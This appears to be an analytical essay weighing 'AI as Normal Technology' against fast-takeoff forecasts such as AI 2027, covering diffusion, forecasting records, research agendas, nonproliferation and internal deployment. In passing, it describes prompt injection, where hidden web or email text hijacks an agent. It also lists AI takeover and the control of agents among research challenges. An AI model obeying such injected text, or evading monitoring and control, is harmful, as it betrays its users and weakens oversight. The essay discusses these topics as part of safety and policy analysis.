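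Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how capable AI would become. This directly supports treating diffusion as a separate dispute, and it means that more capable models alone will not bring economists to agree.

The sample was small, with 69 economists, and only two came from the group chosen for being well known. More importantly, the forecasts are not independent evidence of slow diffusion, because they depend on arguments that others had already made. In their written explanations, economists cited the decades that electrification and personal computers took to raise productivity, and the years needed to build power stations and data centres.

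Low growth is also compatible with serious danger. Some economists pointed out that rapid AI progress could bring war, social collapse or human extinction, any of which would reduce output. The median economist's 80 per cent range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent a year, and growth near the bottom of that range could occur with or without a disaster.

### The economic skeptic

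Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups. "Scaling maximalists", such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect larger models and AI-assisted research to produce human-level AI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think developers need important new ideas first, and they expect human-level AI sometime from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may agree with either group about the technology but doubt it will transform the economy quickly.

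The average economist in Karger's survey fits the last description well, assigning a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030 but forecasting growth close to the historical trend. The RAND report cites Narayanan and Kapoor for this position, but they go further and also reject a fast takeoff.

Someone who doubts that AI will quickly change the economy can still consistently worry about takeoff. The RAND report suggests that labour policy can respond to job losses as they appear, while safety and security measures should be based on AI capabilities.

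### Forecasts of capability

Experts have often underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute convened 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance. AI did reach that standard by 2025.

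Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within about 27 years. Two years later, Murphy's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040 and, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a 20 per cent chance by 2030. In November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The proof meets the panel's wording, but it might not meet a strict reading of the 2023 question because Alpöge guided the early work.

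A single early proof would not show that the panel was badly calibrated, because events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. But other forecasts have missed in the same direction. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

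These errors are only weak evidence against slow diffusion, because mathematicians could check the proof by computer without any hospital or factory changing how it works. The surveys' main forecasts about use and growth are for 2030 and later, so nobody yet knows whether experts have been too cautious there too.

### Two predictions by the critics

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would change their minds, and Narayanan explained why his side makes few predictions with dates. He thought the claim that the outside world limits AI's speed was too broad for a yes-or-no forecasting question, and he preferred to choose many indicators in advance and judge which worldview they fit better. This is reasonable for a broad theory, though it leaves each side more room to judge the results in its own favour.

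He and Kapoor did make two fairly specific predictions in their original essay, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores models on how far their probabilities are from what happens, so lower scores are better. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101.

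The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, described AI as not yet matching the best human forecasters. One reader objected that comparing a single model with the median of many people was unfair, since averaging cancels out individual mistakes. That is a fair complaint about the test, but it does not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which explicitly covered teams of people.

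In early 2026 the Institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the Institute's summary of their answers and argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. Good Judgment has an interest in that conclusion because its business is superforecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor also think people with AI are the right comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting was holding up at that point, but models' scores had been improving steadily, and newer models may since have proved it wrong.

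In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to the prediction about persuasion. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

People who donate to a cause they value are not acting against their own interests, even though it costs them money, and neither is someone who changes their mind after a debate. The study therefore does not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, but it considerably weakens their reason for making it, which was that human performance at such tasks is already close to the limit. Professional canvassers are trained in persuasion, yet they evidently performed far below that limit.

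### The personal assistant

In the same conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan about a general-purpose assistant that, in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights "out of the box", well enough that he would want to use it. He replied, "That would definitely be a big shift." He said developers had run into about half a dozen obstacles, including unreliability, cost, missing context and prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in an email hijacks an agent. If they overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application, it would "significantly change my evaluation", he said.

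Companies launched such products within that period. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In October, CNA reported that Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

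Narayanan's test also required the assistant to work well, which the number of accounts cannot show, since many of those people may have tried Muse only once. Better evidence would be how often users let an agent spend money without checking, how often it makes a costly mistake, and whether attackers can still hijack it. If the agents do well on those measures, Narayanan should, by his own account, revise his view of how quickly AI will affect the world. His July defence of the normal-technology framework came before both launches, so it does not address them.

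The same products are evidence against one of Cotra's expectations. She worried that AI companies would direct their models mainly towards AI research, earn just enough to keep going, and not bother building a great assistant because it would be much easier to build after an intelligence explosion. Two of the largest companies are now competing to sell such an assistant. They could still be keeping better models for their researchers, but they have put more effort into products than her scenario implied.

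### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* gives dates for its events, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts. In the scenario, the US Defense Department begins contracting with the leading AI company in late 2026. The AI Futures Project pointed out that the department's 2025 contracts with four companies came more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

A more important milestone in the scenario is that AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. That estimate is about benchmark scores, not algorithms, but it suggests that actual progress has not been far behind the scenario on this milestone.

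The scenario's hardest predictions can't be checked yet. It has AI that codes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The forecast for superintelligence later moved to 2034, but by October 2026 the median in the scenario's forecasting model was mid-2030. Because the date moved seven years later and then about four years earlier within eighteen months, it is a poor basis for planning around any particular year.

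The AI Futures Project never claimed to know the exact year. A few months after publishing its scenario, it wrote that AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement "sometime in the next 2 - 10 years". That range expresses its uncertainty more honestly than a story can, but the forecast cannot be proven wrong before 2035.

Their estimate that events are moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace is easier to test. Counting from publication in April 2025, the superhuman programmer would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028 at that pace, several years before their revised date for autonomous coding in the early 2030s. The estimate covers only the scenario's early steps, and the later ones may take longer. If no superhuman programmer exists by early 2028, either progress will have slowed or the early milestones will have been a poor guide to the difficult ones.

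## What the dispute means for which questions to research

People have to choose research topics now, although forecasts of AI progress are too unreliable to say which year to prepare for. Critics who call fast-takeoff research misdirected could mean any of the following:

- It is wasted, because an intelligence explosion is unlikely and the same people could have worked on something else.
- It is harmful, because it leads governments to adopt remedies that make things worse if AI is a normal technology.
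- It is futile, because nobody can foresee such a different world well enough to prepare for it.

Evidence of slow diffusion mainly supports the charge that the research is wasted effort. Whether a remedy does harm depends on how it works. A licensing scheme for powerful models might do harm even if a takeoff is fairly likely, while a study of who should own asteroids might be wasted effort without harming anyone. Whether trying to plan ahead is futile depends on how detailed the predictions need to be.

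### Which challenges matter even if change is slow

One way to test whether this research is wasted is to ask what would still be worth studying today if AI took fifty years to change society. The table sorts the ten challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by this test. The sorting is a matter of judgement.

| Challenge | Useful now even if change is slow | Could wait if change is slow |
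|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Monitoring and controlling AI agents | Controlling systems far beyond human ability |
| Highly destructive technologies | Screening DNA orders; stockpiling protective equipment | Limits on arsenals built by automated industry |
| Power-concentrating mechanisms | Market concentration; police and military use of AI | Stopping a company from building a robot army |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | Mass surveillance | Regimes run by permanently loyal AI officials |
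| AI agents and digital minds | Liability for what agents do | Votes for minds that can copy themselves |
| Space governance | Rights to mine asteroids | Rules for settling other stars |
| New competitive pressures | Companies that cut corners on safety | Blackmail with weapons nobody has built yet |
| Epistemic disruption | Persuasion and fact-checking | Coping with a flood of radical new ideas |
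| Abundance | Who shares in the gains from AI | Dividing up a suddenly enormous economy |
| Unknown unknowns | Technical expertise in government | Plans for particular inventions |

Every challenge includes some work that would be useful in a slow transition. Much of it concerns harms that Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the erosion of social trust matter far more than the catastrophes that worry most safety researchers.

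The two pairs of authors would still study these harms differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to cause them by using AI to pursue their ordinary interests, so a researcher who agreed with them might study competition law or working conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a small group could seize a country with an automated army. That calls for research on who can give orders to military AI and when the AI should refuse them.

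The charge of waste is strongest against the work in the right-hand column. MacAskill and Moorhouse would themselves put off most work on nanotechnology and on technology for shaping people's preferences, though they want at least a few people to develop expertise in them. For some other distant problems, they suggest conditional rules. For example, countries could agree to limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only after an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. If neither happened, the countries would have lost little more than their negotiators' time.

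### The costs of preparing too early or too late

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation would waste few resources if it turned out to be unnecessary. They compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started.

Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument in their RAND report. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, monitoring and ways to test AI systems, but these are useful anyway.

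However, premature rules can favour large companies over startups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Sarma and colleagues also warn that arguing that one mistake would be worse than another can justify almost any amount of spending.

Suppose a $20 million programme would prevent $20 billion of damage in a fast takeoff. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of a fast takeoff is above one in 1,000. If its supporters raise their estimate of the damage to $2 trillion, any chance above one in 100,000 is enough. These figures are invented, but real estimates of such damage would have little more evidence behind them.

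Most of the costs Sarma and colleagues list come from regulation. A research paper doesn't impose compliance costs on a startup, so the argument from unequal costs supports studying a fast takeoff more strongly than it supports passing laws to prevent one. The main drawback of the research is that it takes up the time of people who could have studied something else.

Governments need to prepare early for slow change too. They can adjust labour policy as job losses appear, but Sarma and colleagues point out that building the capacity for better unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government that began this work only after job losses appeared would be too late to help many of the workers.

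### How many people already work on each problem

Whether researchers' time is better spent on one field or the other depends partly on how many people already work in each. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replies that such questions already receive far more attention. It estimates that major AI conferences publish at least 10 papers on concerns such as bias and fairness for every paper on catastrophic misalignment.

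This is a rough measure, and the group says elsewhere in the essay that it dislikes counting papers because the counts are too easy to game. It also compares staff numbers. Microsoft reported more than 400 people in its responsible AI division in 2024. A 2022 estimate projected that about 500 people worldwide would be working on alignment and extinction risk by 2025. If a quarter of them worked at companies, that would be 125, fewer than in Microsoft's division alone. But this comparison leaves out universities and non-profits, which would employ most of the 500.

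The two sides are also counting different things. Narayanan and Kapoor particularly want research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, which a count of fairness papers would largely miss. A field can have thousands of papers on biased algorithms and very few on whether a hospital could recover from an AI-assisted attack. The 10-to-1 estimate is a good reply to the claim that catastrophic risk dominates AI research as a whole, but it doesn't show that the questions Narayanan and Kapoor want to fund are well covered.

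### Whether to use probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable basis for AI, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. They think the effects of policies meant to prevent a catastrophe are just as uncertain, and that some of these policies might increase the danger. They also argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

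"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. The paper does not count nuclear war as speculative, because more observations would do little to settle whether it will happen.

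The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction fails because forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. It adds that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take that risk seriously.

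The AI Futures Project also compares Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to a debate early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The group accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of reasoning like the base-raters and treating great uncertainty as if it meant safety. One pandemic cannot show which approach is usually right, and the group itself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910 as a possible counterexample.

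The accusation is only partly fair. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting and readiness to change course, none of which would make sense if they assumed that AI was safe. But people who refuse to give a probability that AI will be normal still have to judge how likely that is when two policies conflict. If they choose the policy that works better if AI is normal, they are implicitly judging that it probably will be.

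Their argument about freedom applies to bans and licences, not to research grants, which restrict nobody. A risk could be too uncertain to justify a ban and still be worth studying. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. The planners look for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle without preparation. A fast takeoff meets these criteria even for many people who don't expect one.

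### Resilience and nonproliferation

The charge of harm is mostly about nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI models. Governments could do this by restricting chip exports, requiring developers to have licences, or banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source.

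They doubt that nonproliferation would work for long. In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, they note that controlling nuclear weapons has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent obstacle in AI, where the main techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. They accept export controls on chips as a modest measure but do not expect the controls to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach.

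They also think nonproliferation would do harm. If a few companies supplied nearly every model, a single flaw could affect all the products built on them, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that safety research needs. Governments that relied on restrictions might also neglect other defences, which would leave them badly exposed if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

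Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to grow, because keeping dangerous models scarce would take stricter controls each time training became cheaper. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

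Most of the resilience measures in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay would help whether or not AI is a normal technology, including a stronger free press, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. A smaller number would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. These include open model releases, more competition between developers, and several regulators in place of one. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these "cautiously" and be ready to change course.

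The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading powerful AI more widely would help governments respond to a crisis. It asks whether a government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It says hardly any safety group wants to ban open models while leaving companies alone. The project would focus on treaties between countries and on large companies, which it expects to reach dangerous capabilities first. Limits on these companies might reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

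A delay of a few months can also be worthwhile. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion. The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Three months would help a software company that could fix its products in six weeks, but would do little for slower organisations such as school districts. Researchers could study how long each restriction delays attackers and which defences people could finish in that time. The answers would be useful whichever side is right about takeoff.

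The charge of harm applies to only part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's agenda. They suggest that one country, or a group of allies, might build a strong lead in AI so that it could slow down at the most dangerous stage. If AI is a normal technology, pursuing such a lead could increase international rivalry for little benefit. But they warn that merging all advanced AI development into a single project could concentrate power. Many of their proposals, such as helping civil servants use AI, would not restrict anyone.

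### How much foresight the work needs

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of the objection that governance research on an intelligence explosion is futile. They write that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the coming century would have missed many of its main challenges. They therefore prefer measures that improve decisions in general, and specific measures that seem good across many possible futures.

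Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals require very little prediction, such as having agencies hire skilled people who lack formal qualifications, pay experts in AI policy and security more, and train staff to use AI. Deciding which political rights a digital mind should have requires much more, because one would need to know what such minds were like and whether they were conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse sensibly recommend research on those rights more than immediate legislation, but researchers could still miss what turns out to matter.

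Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the start of the Industrial Revolution is a much stronger objection to research on digital minds than to research on recursive self-improvement. AI companies are openly trying to achieve recursive self-improvement and can already begin to measure it.

### What the new research agendas cover

The critics now study recursive self-improvement themselves. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues founded a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). The first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also plans to study the benefits and harms of AI, labour market disruption, and ways to strengthen institutions and resilience.

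Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who take AI's potential seriously but ignore bottlenecks, among whom they count many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also criticise people who notice the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed. They want to find out which bottlenecks society should remove. In medicine, for example, one person might say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and another might reply that clinical trials take years. STABL would then ask whether regulators could safely speed up drug testing, perhaps by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

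Anthropic (2026) published a broader agenda in May for the Anthropic Institute, its group for studying AI's effects on society. The agenda's four parts are economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI-driven research and development.

The critics would welcome many of its questions about diffusion. It asks what leads firms to adopt AI, whether AI is spreading like earlier general-purpose technologies, and how people will become experts if AI does the work that juniors used to learn from. It also asks whether companies and governments could adjust the speed of diffusion in each industry, as a central bank adjusts interest rates.

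Other questions assume that a takeoff is possible. In its agenda, Anthropic asks which measurements would give early warning of recursive self-improvement and how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. The drill would test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions under pressure. Anthropic also asks where someone could intervene to slow an explosion, and whether governments or companies should have that power.

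Anthropic can study its own internal records, but it has a commercial interest in the results. It promises to publish more detail about how AI has sped up its work, though it withheld from the public much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment. STABL is more independent but has less access. Their research would be more useful if each could check the other's, which would require companies to give outside researchers more data.

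### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, researchers from both camps attended a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

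The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

The two sides disagree about how anyone could build strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will get there by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit its speed. This makes the disagreement easier to study, because researchers could look at which skills models gain from training inside a company and which they gain only from use outside it.

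The signatories also agree on several policies:

- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine their systems during and after training.
- Governments should build enough technical expertise to follow the industry.
- AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence, because alignment remains unsolved.
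- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it.

When opponents agree on a policy, that is some evidence that it makes sense under both views, but it doesn't make their shared forecasts reliable. They expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis already makes that forecast look doubtful.

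### Rules and research on internal deployment

Both camps also agreed that rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret. They want information about capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control to reach the public quickly. The objection from slow diffusion does least to weaken the case for fast-takeoff research on this kind of transparency, because the critics endorse it too.

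California took a step in this direction in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers risks from their internal use of models. Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so they might inform only officials. The act doesn't require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI.

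Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains in capability, and they want companies to develop a standard way to track it. A company that reported alone might help its competitors or attract regulators, so the researchers suggest an industry-wide agreement, perhaps with the government's help.

Researchers would first have to decide how to measure the share of AI research that AI does. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, a threshold close to the one MacAskill and Moorhouse use to mark the start of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's figures on the tasks its agents complete don't show what share of the company's research the agents do. Agents could complete half of the tasks while people still made every important decision.

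Even a good marker might not lead anyone to act. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and reached the top of one benchmark after another without any dramatic change in policy. They advise against thresholds that trigger a response automatically, because people dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it. A fire drill could show who would receive the figures, who could order a company to slow down, and how long the decision would take.

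### Open-weight models

The agendas still conflict over the release of powerful open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think open models protect against concentrated power and help defenders and outside researchers, though they acknowledge that releasing them could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The AI Futures Project is less worried about today's open models than about the leading companies, but if it is right about takeoff, an open model released a few months after the best ones could be extremely dangerous.

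Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to change course if necessary is hard to apply here because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A mistaken restriction is less permanent. A government can repeal a licensing rule, as the United States eventually repealed its restrictions on encryption, though repeal can be hard if officials or large companies benefit from the rule.

This gives both camps a reason to study what should happen before each release. They could test what an attacker could do with the model after removing its safeguards, and compare that with what attackers can already do with other tools. They could also estimate how long the most exposed organisations would need to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor already favour judging open models by the extra risk they add. Their opponents would probably demand a larger margin of safety, but both camps could use the same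 tests.
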